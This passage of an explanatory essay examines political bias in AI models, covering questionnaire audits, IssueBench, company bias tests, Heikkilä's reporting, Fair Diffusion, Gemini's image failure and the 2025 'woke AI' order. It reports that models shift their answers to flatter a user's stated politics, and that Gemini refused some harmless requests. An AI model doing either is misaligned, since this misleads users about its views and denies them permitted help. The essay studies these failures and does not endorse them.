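The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes, a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's model did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. The multiple-choice test may therefore be partly measuring a tendency to agree.

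The first of these objections mostly doesn't apply to the Feng study, which was one of the two in the review that allowed free responses. But Feng and colleagues still had to classify every response as agreement or disagreement. They dropped responses when the detector was unsure, and these tended to be the ones without a clear stance, so a model that mostly hedged could still get a definite position on the chart. They also tested the effect of wording with several prompts and paraphrases, and called the results "moderately stable".

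The scoring causes a further problem. The website does not publish its formula, so Debevc and colleagues worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Each score is a constant c plus the points wᵢ(aᵢ) for the answer aᵢ given to each statement i: s = c + Σ wᵢ(aᵢ). Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, while 43 count towards the social one and one counts towards neither. Because so few statements decide the economic score, each counts for more, and someone answering at random would typically land about 2 points from the centre on that axis, compared with about 1.2 on the social axis.

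In the 2023 chart, the 14 models were on average 2.97 points from the centre on social questions and 0.87 on economic ones. Comparing these distances with the figures above suggests that the social leanings were real and that many of the economic ones could have been chance, though the comparison is rough because Feng and colleagues averaged several responses from some models. A model can also score near the centre without being moderate. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested did so because its answers had no consistent political direction.

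*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as reasonable to use because models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. This is compatible with the results of critics such as Röttger and colleagues. Both models they examined closely stayed in the left-libertarian quarter no matter how the researchers phrased the multiple-choice question. The test seems good enough to find the general direction of a model's answers, but not to rank two models a point or two apart.

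### Measurements since 2023

Most later audits have also found a liberal-left tilt, though its size varies with the topic, wording and model, according to the overview in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). Researchers have increasingly moved from questionnaires to tasks that resemble ordinary use.

The largest such test is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). It combines 3,916 real requests for help with writing, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in three framings, which gives 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran a reduced set on eight models from 2024. Even when the prompt was neutral, each model repeated one stance at least half the time on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was for or against rather than balanced. Some of this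 consistency is desirable, since the issues include domestic violence and white supremacy, but most of them are contested. The researchers also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the political compass test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. All six models leaned left on all three tests. On the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Introducing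 the asker as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume that a user who gives no identity expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models which option such a user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the change in the answers themselves is large, so a single score can't describe what a conservative user will get from a chatbot.

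OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in late 2025. By then, Fortune (2025) reported, the Trump administration's procurement rules had made bias a business risk for AI companies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Responses to heated liberal questions were more biased than responses to heated conservative ones.

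OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often bias appears when someone asks about politics. OpenAI wrote the standard itself and used its own model to grade the responses.

Anthropic asked models for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A model did well if it put equal effort into both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. As a check, GPT-5 graded some of the pairs,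 and the two graders agreed 92 per cent of the time. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful without doing what the prompt asked.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because Claude ran with its standing instructions from Anthropic, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions. Such instructions can make a real difference. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

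Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness in one test and leaned left in another. These results are compatible, because a model can argue equally well for either side on request and still favour liberal answers when it has to choose. The model is from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

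## What harm did Heikkilä see in bias, and what remedies did she report?

Heikkilä usually described bias as already hurting people, including herself in the Lensa case. In her articles and newsletters on image generators and chatbots, she also described harms that had not yet happened, and the evidence for the two kinds of harm is quite different.

| Harm | When she raised it | Basis at the time |
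|---|---|---|
| Demeaning pictures of real customers | December 2022 | Her own avatars and those of colleagues |
| Stereotyped defaults in products on sale | March 2023 | The Stable Bias audit |
| Easy access to fake nudes of women and children | December 2022 | Short-term prediction |
| Biased pictures becoming training data | December 2022 | A researcher's longer-term prediction |
| American culture dominating generated pictures | Spring 2023 | Prediction |
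| A health chatbot refusing advice on abortion | August 2023 | Hypothetical example |

The Lensa avatars caused what researchers call representational harm because they showed a person in a degrading way, whether or not she lost money or a job as a result. In the newsletter version for MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä called the experience "crushingly disappointing" and described it alongside things people had done to her as an Asian woman, such as making crude comments about her body or mistaking her for the only other Asian person in the room. That context explains why she took the avatars seriously.

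When DALL-E 2 depicts executives as white men, the harm is less direct because the people in the pictures don't exist. It depends on what viewers come to believe, or on who is left out of the advertisements and textbooks that use such pictures. The audit showed that the model's default images were skewed, but it didn't measure their effect on viewers.

### The predictions

Fake nudes have become a problem. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Bias is only part of the cause, because although a model trained on many sexual pictures of women makes such abuse easier, a person still has to ask for the picture and a company has to allow it.

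The prediction about training data came from Caliskan, whom Heikkilä had interviewed about Lensa. People post generated pictures online, developers scrape the web again, and the next model learns from the last one's stereotypes. Heikkilä called this "a truly frightening thought". The bias would grow only if the generated pictures were more skewed than the material they joined, a condition she didn't discuss. For example, if women are 30 per cent of the engineers in a collection of photographs but 10 per cent of those a generator draws, their share falls to 20 per cent when generated pictures make up half of the next collection. If the generator drew women 30 per cent of the time, their share would stay the same. Short prompts tend to give skewed pictures, so the worry is reasonable, but developers can filter or rebalance what they scrape.

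A small test offers some evidence for the worry about American culture. In AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, the reporter Naiara Bellio describes giving the same prompts to Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Kandinsky, a Russian model, with 16 pictures per generator for each prompt. Midjourney's presidential candidates were all white, male and American. Firefly took account of the user's country and put Spanish or German flags behind its candidates, but the scenes still looked like American campaign rallies. Neither country holds popular presidential elections, because Spain is a monarchy and Germany's president is elected indirectly.

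Heikkilä's example of a health chatbot that refuses to give advice on abortion or contraception was hypothetical, and the study she was reporting on did not test it. Such a refusal could come from a model's political lean, but it could just as well come from a cautious company telling its chatbot to avoid the subject. Her 2025 report on medical AI has better evidence of danger in health advice, although the researchers tested models' recommendations and did not track what happened to patients.

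### Do biased models change what people think?

A chatbot's political lean matters more if it influences the chatbot's users. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for this influence with a randomised experiment in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*. American voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preferences as the chatbot, even when they were only looking for information.

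Five points is the upper end of the effect, and the figure doesn't show how long the effect lasts. But random assignment makes the result much stronger evidence than a questionnaire given to a model, because the voters who talked to the chatbot should otherwise have resembled those who did not. The result also supports Heikkilä's argument that political bias in a model can affect people, which the 2023 study could not do.

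Aldahoul and colleagues also dispute the common finding that the political biases of language models are small. They compared 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of voters, and found that a model's modest overall lean was often the average of extreme views that pointed in opposite directions on different topics. Someone who asks such a model about only one of those topics won't get a centrist answer.

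### Present harms and extinction risk

In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many researchers called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In The Algorithm the following week, Heikkilä agreed with critics who said that worry about future risks distracts from harms AI is already causing. Her examples included biased systems that trap people in poverty or lead to wrongful arrests. She objected to the priority given to catastrophe, but she also made predictions of her own, and the rest of the newsletter warned of a near future in which the internet is full of AI-driven spam and scams.

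Her newsletter of 19 June 2023, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Heikkilä, 2023), relies more on reporting. She had visited Meta's Paris office, where the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea of a superintelligent takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, gave a fuller argument. Pineau said that people discussing risk rationally multiply the probability of an outcome by its severity, but those worried about extinction treat the severity as infinite. Any probability above zero then makes the product infinite, so no other harm can seem as important.

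Pineau's argument works against anyone who uses an infinite cost. Someone who puts the cost at eight billion lives, which is finite, can still compare it with other harms, and the comparison depends on the probability. Heikkilä did not raise this reply. She mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagreed with him, but gave none of their reasons. Her choice of speakers and the word "meme" in the headline favour the sceptics. But she pointed out that Meta had its own interest, since it had been slower than its competitors to release advanced products and was counting on open models for an advantage.

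Neither newsletter offers evidence that one worry draws attention away from the other, beyond the opinions of those quoted. The June issue contains some evidence against the claim. During the public argument about extinction, the European Parliament had just approved draft rules that would ban predictive policing and real-time biometric identification, both present concerns. The issue also mentions a letter in which researchers at a conference on fairness and accountability asked policymakers to concentrate on current harms. An essay in TIME argued that the two sets of problems have common causes, since private companies decide which risks are acceptable and the public has little say over what they build. If that is right, a rule requiring companies to submit to outside testing could help with both.

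### Changing who appears in a picture

In 2023 Heikkilä covered Fair Diffusion, a method from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Hugging Face. With it, a user could generate a picture of a chief executive and then replace the white man in it with a woman or a person of another ethnicity, without retraining the model or collecting new data.

As the model removes noise to form a picture, Fair Diffusion adds a second instruction to the user's prompt. This pushes the picture towards one concept, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person". The rest of the scene stays largely the same. To correct bias across a set of pictures, the user lists the occupations concerned and chooses how often to push in each direction. With a setting of 50 per cent, about half of the firefighters should be women.

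Fair Diffusion handles only two genders, so it can't help with the depiction of non-binary people, whom the Stable Bias researchers had included in their prompts. It also leaves users to choose the target. They could make women half of the firefighters shown or match women's real share of the job, and engineering can't settle which is fairer. Every such method has this limit, but Fair Diffusion at least makes the choice visible, because someone has to type in the number.

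Companies have mostly made the choice out of public view. AlgorithmWatch reported that Firefly seems to rewrite users' prompts to vary skin tone and gender, and found this method blunt and the results sometimes comical. The method also didn't solve harder cases. When Bellio asked Firefly and two other generators for a Ghanaian doctor talking with a child in an Oslo hospital, none of them ever drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child.

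Google's Gemini is the best-known example of this kind of failure. In February 2024, Google suspended the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after users shared its images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. He said the system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

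A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's ethnicity open, so variety is a sensible default, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 mostly settles it. The correction failed because it treated both requests the same way, and a better correction has to depend on what the user has left open. The case is therefore poor evidence that companies should leave the defaults alone, since DALL-E 2's white male accountants were also inaccurate.

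### Asking a language model to be fair

Heikkilä also reported that researchers at Anthropic found that large language models produce less biased answers when asked to. The researchers tested models of different sizes with questions designed to draw out stereotypes, then added an instruction to avoid them. The ability appeared in models with about 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and generally improved with size and with more training on human feedback.

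One of their tests asked whether a law student should be admitted to a course, and varied only the student's race. The largest model slightly favoured white students when it wasn't told to ignore race. When it was told to ignore race and to reason through the problem first, it favoured Black students. Instructions meant to reduce bias can evidently overcorrect it, much as Google's tuning did.

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, accepts that prompting can make a model's responses less biased but doubts that it removes the underlying bias. Resnik cites Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models said positive things about African Americans when asked directly but showed prejudice against text written in African American dialect. A user who asks for fairness can correct only the biases that the request activates, and an auditor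 who asks a model for its opinions is limited in the same way.

### Customised chatbots and open disclosure

OpenAI told Heikkilä in 2023 that it was working on chatbots that users could customise to represent different politics and worldviews. Soroush Vosoughi, the Dartmouth researcher she interviewed for the August article, had worked on a related method for steering a model's output towards or away from a given ideology. Customisation avoids the need to find one setting that suits everybody.

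The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, also warns that AI systems with different political preferences could worsen polarisation, as users seek out the ones that reinforce what they already believe. Some of this reinforcement already happens without any settings. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted their answers sharply when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and such a user may not realise this is happening, unlike someone who chooses a conservative chatbot.

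Heikkilä herself wanted companies to audit their models, track political biases and tell customers about the known ones, so that people could treat the answers with some scepticism. Shibani Santurkar, who led the comparison of models with opinion polls, took a similar position. She told Stanford HAI that her team was not calling any particular lean good or bad, but that developers and users should be able to see it.

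A great advantage of disclosure is that people with opposite politics can read the same audit without agreeing on what a neutral model would be. It is less clear that disclosure protects anyone. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people familiar with language models were no less easily persuaded than others. This does not show that disclosure would fail, because general familiarity isn't the same as a specific warning, but it is evidence against the hope that informed users will discount what they read. A notice to customers also does nothing for people who never use the product, such as a patient whose doctor relies on it. An audit helps them only if it leads to a repair.

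### Is an unbiased chatbot "technically impossible"?

Musk said in 2023 that he would build a "truth-seeking" alternative to the chatbots he considered politically correct. Heikkilä replied in her August newsletter that an unbiased, purely fact-based chatbot was a nice idea but "technically impossible". She cited the Feng study of 14 models and Chan Park, one of its co-authors, who held that no language model can be entirely free of political bias.

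Every tested model had some political leaning, but that doesn't prove a neutral model is impossible. The political compass test also guaranteed part of the result, because a model that calmly set out both sides had no good way to score as neutral.

Resnik bases a stronger argument on how pretraining scores a model's predictions. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ q, where p is the real probability of each word and q is the model's estimate. Suppose 90 per cent of sentences about a nurse continue with "she" and 10 per cent with "he". A model that predicts those shares has an error of about 0.47 bits, while one that gives the two words equal chances has an error of 1 bit. Because pretraining reduces this error, it will push the second model towards the stereotype.

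Resnik compares three statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, while the other two happen to be true at present. Only the third would be improper to use when guessing who at a party is a nurse. All three appear in text as word patterns, and Resnik argues that a model has no basis for telling the acceptable patterns from the unacceptable one.

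This is convincing about pretraining but weaker about finished chatbots, because developers then train them with people's judgements of which answers are good, and those judgements contain information about what is acceptable. Resnik replies that the judges follow goals set by the developers and that the underlying associations survive. Both points may be true, but a company can still reduce the bias in what its chatbot tells people, which is what most users care about. Resnik is also writing about harmful social bias, and removing every stereotype about nurses from a model would not settle how it should answer a question about taxes.

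The difficulty there is not technical: nobody has a neutral standard to aim for. A developer could match the average opinion of the public, but Stanford HAI reports that Santurkar's team considered even that a potentially problematic goal, since the public can be wrong. The midpoint between two parties moves with every election and is different in Sweden and Texas. Equal effort for both sides suits a debate over health policy but not one over whether vaccines cause autism. Each standard is defensible for some questions, and a model can meet one while failing another, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

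Rationale's *It's fantasy to think AI can be free from bias and ideology* (2025) compares chatbots to maps. A flat map of a round world has to distort something, and the Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is really 14 times its size. The article concludes that a chatbot's answers, like maps, always project a worldview. But the comparison also supports the other side, because some maps are much better than others for a stated purpose. Mapmakers can preserve relative areas if they accept distorted shapes, and readers can measure how well they have done it.

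The same reply applies to chatbots. The Manhattan Institute asks for accurate content and neutrality on lawful normative views, with independent platforms to monitor the results. That goal is unclear in borderline cases, but developers can get closer to it, and some failures are obvious without any agreement about where the political centre lies. Rationale's examples of bias include Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek withholding information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, an omission anyone can check against the historical record.

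Heikkilä was right that a perfectly unbiased chatbot is out of reach, but her word "technically" wrongly implies that the obstacle is technical. Her phrase also leaves open how close a company can get. She seems to have thought that progress was possible, since she reported on ways of reducing bias.

### Who decides what is neutral?

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "preventing woke AI in the federal government", which set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The administration wanted these models to be "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion, the usual term for programmes that support under-represented groups, as an example of such an ideology. It also cited an image generator that had changed the race and sex of historical figures.

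Rationale sees a contradiction in demanding unbiased AI while dictating how models should treat diversity. The order's supporters could answer that it only removes a slant that companies added on purpose, and companies do sometimes add one, as with Gemini. But removing it does not make a model neutral, because an image generator without any adjustment returns to the defaults of its training data, in which a chief executive is a white man. An official who calls the adjustment ideological and the default objective is therefore also choosing a standard.

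Musk's Grok had a similar problem in the opposite direction. Its standing instructions reportedly told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and in July 2025 it produced antisemitic posts. Rationale takes this as proof that correcting one bias always creates another. Neither Grok's posts nor Gemini's soldiers can prove a general rule, but both are good reasons to test a change before releasing it.

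The order also lets suppliers meet part of its requirements by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. Heikkilä had asked for something close to this two years earlier, but she wanted companies to inform their customers in general, while the order has them report to a government that has already said which ideology it objects to.
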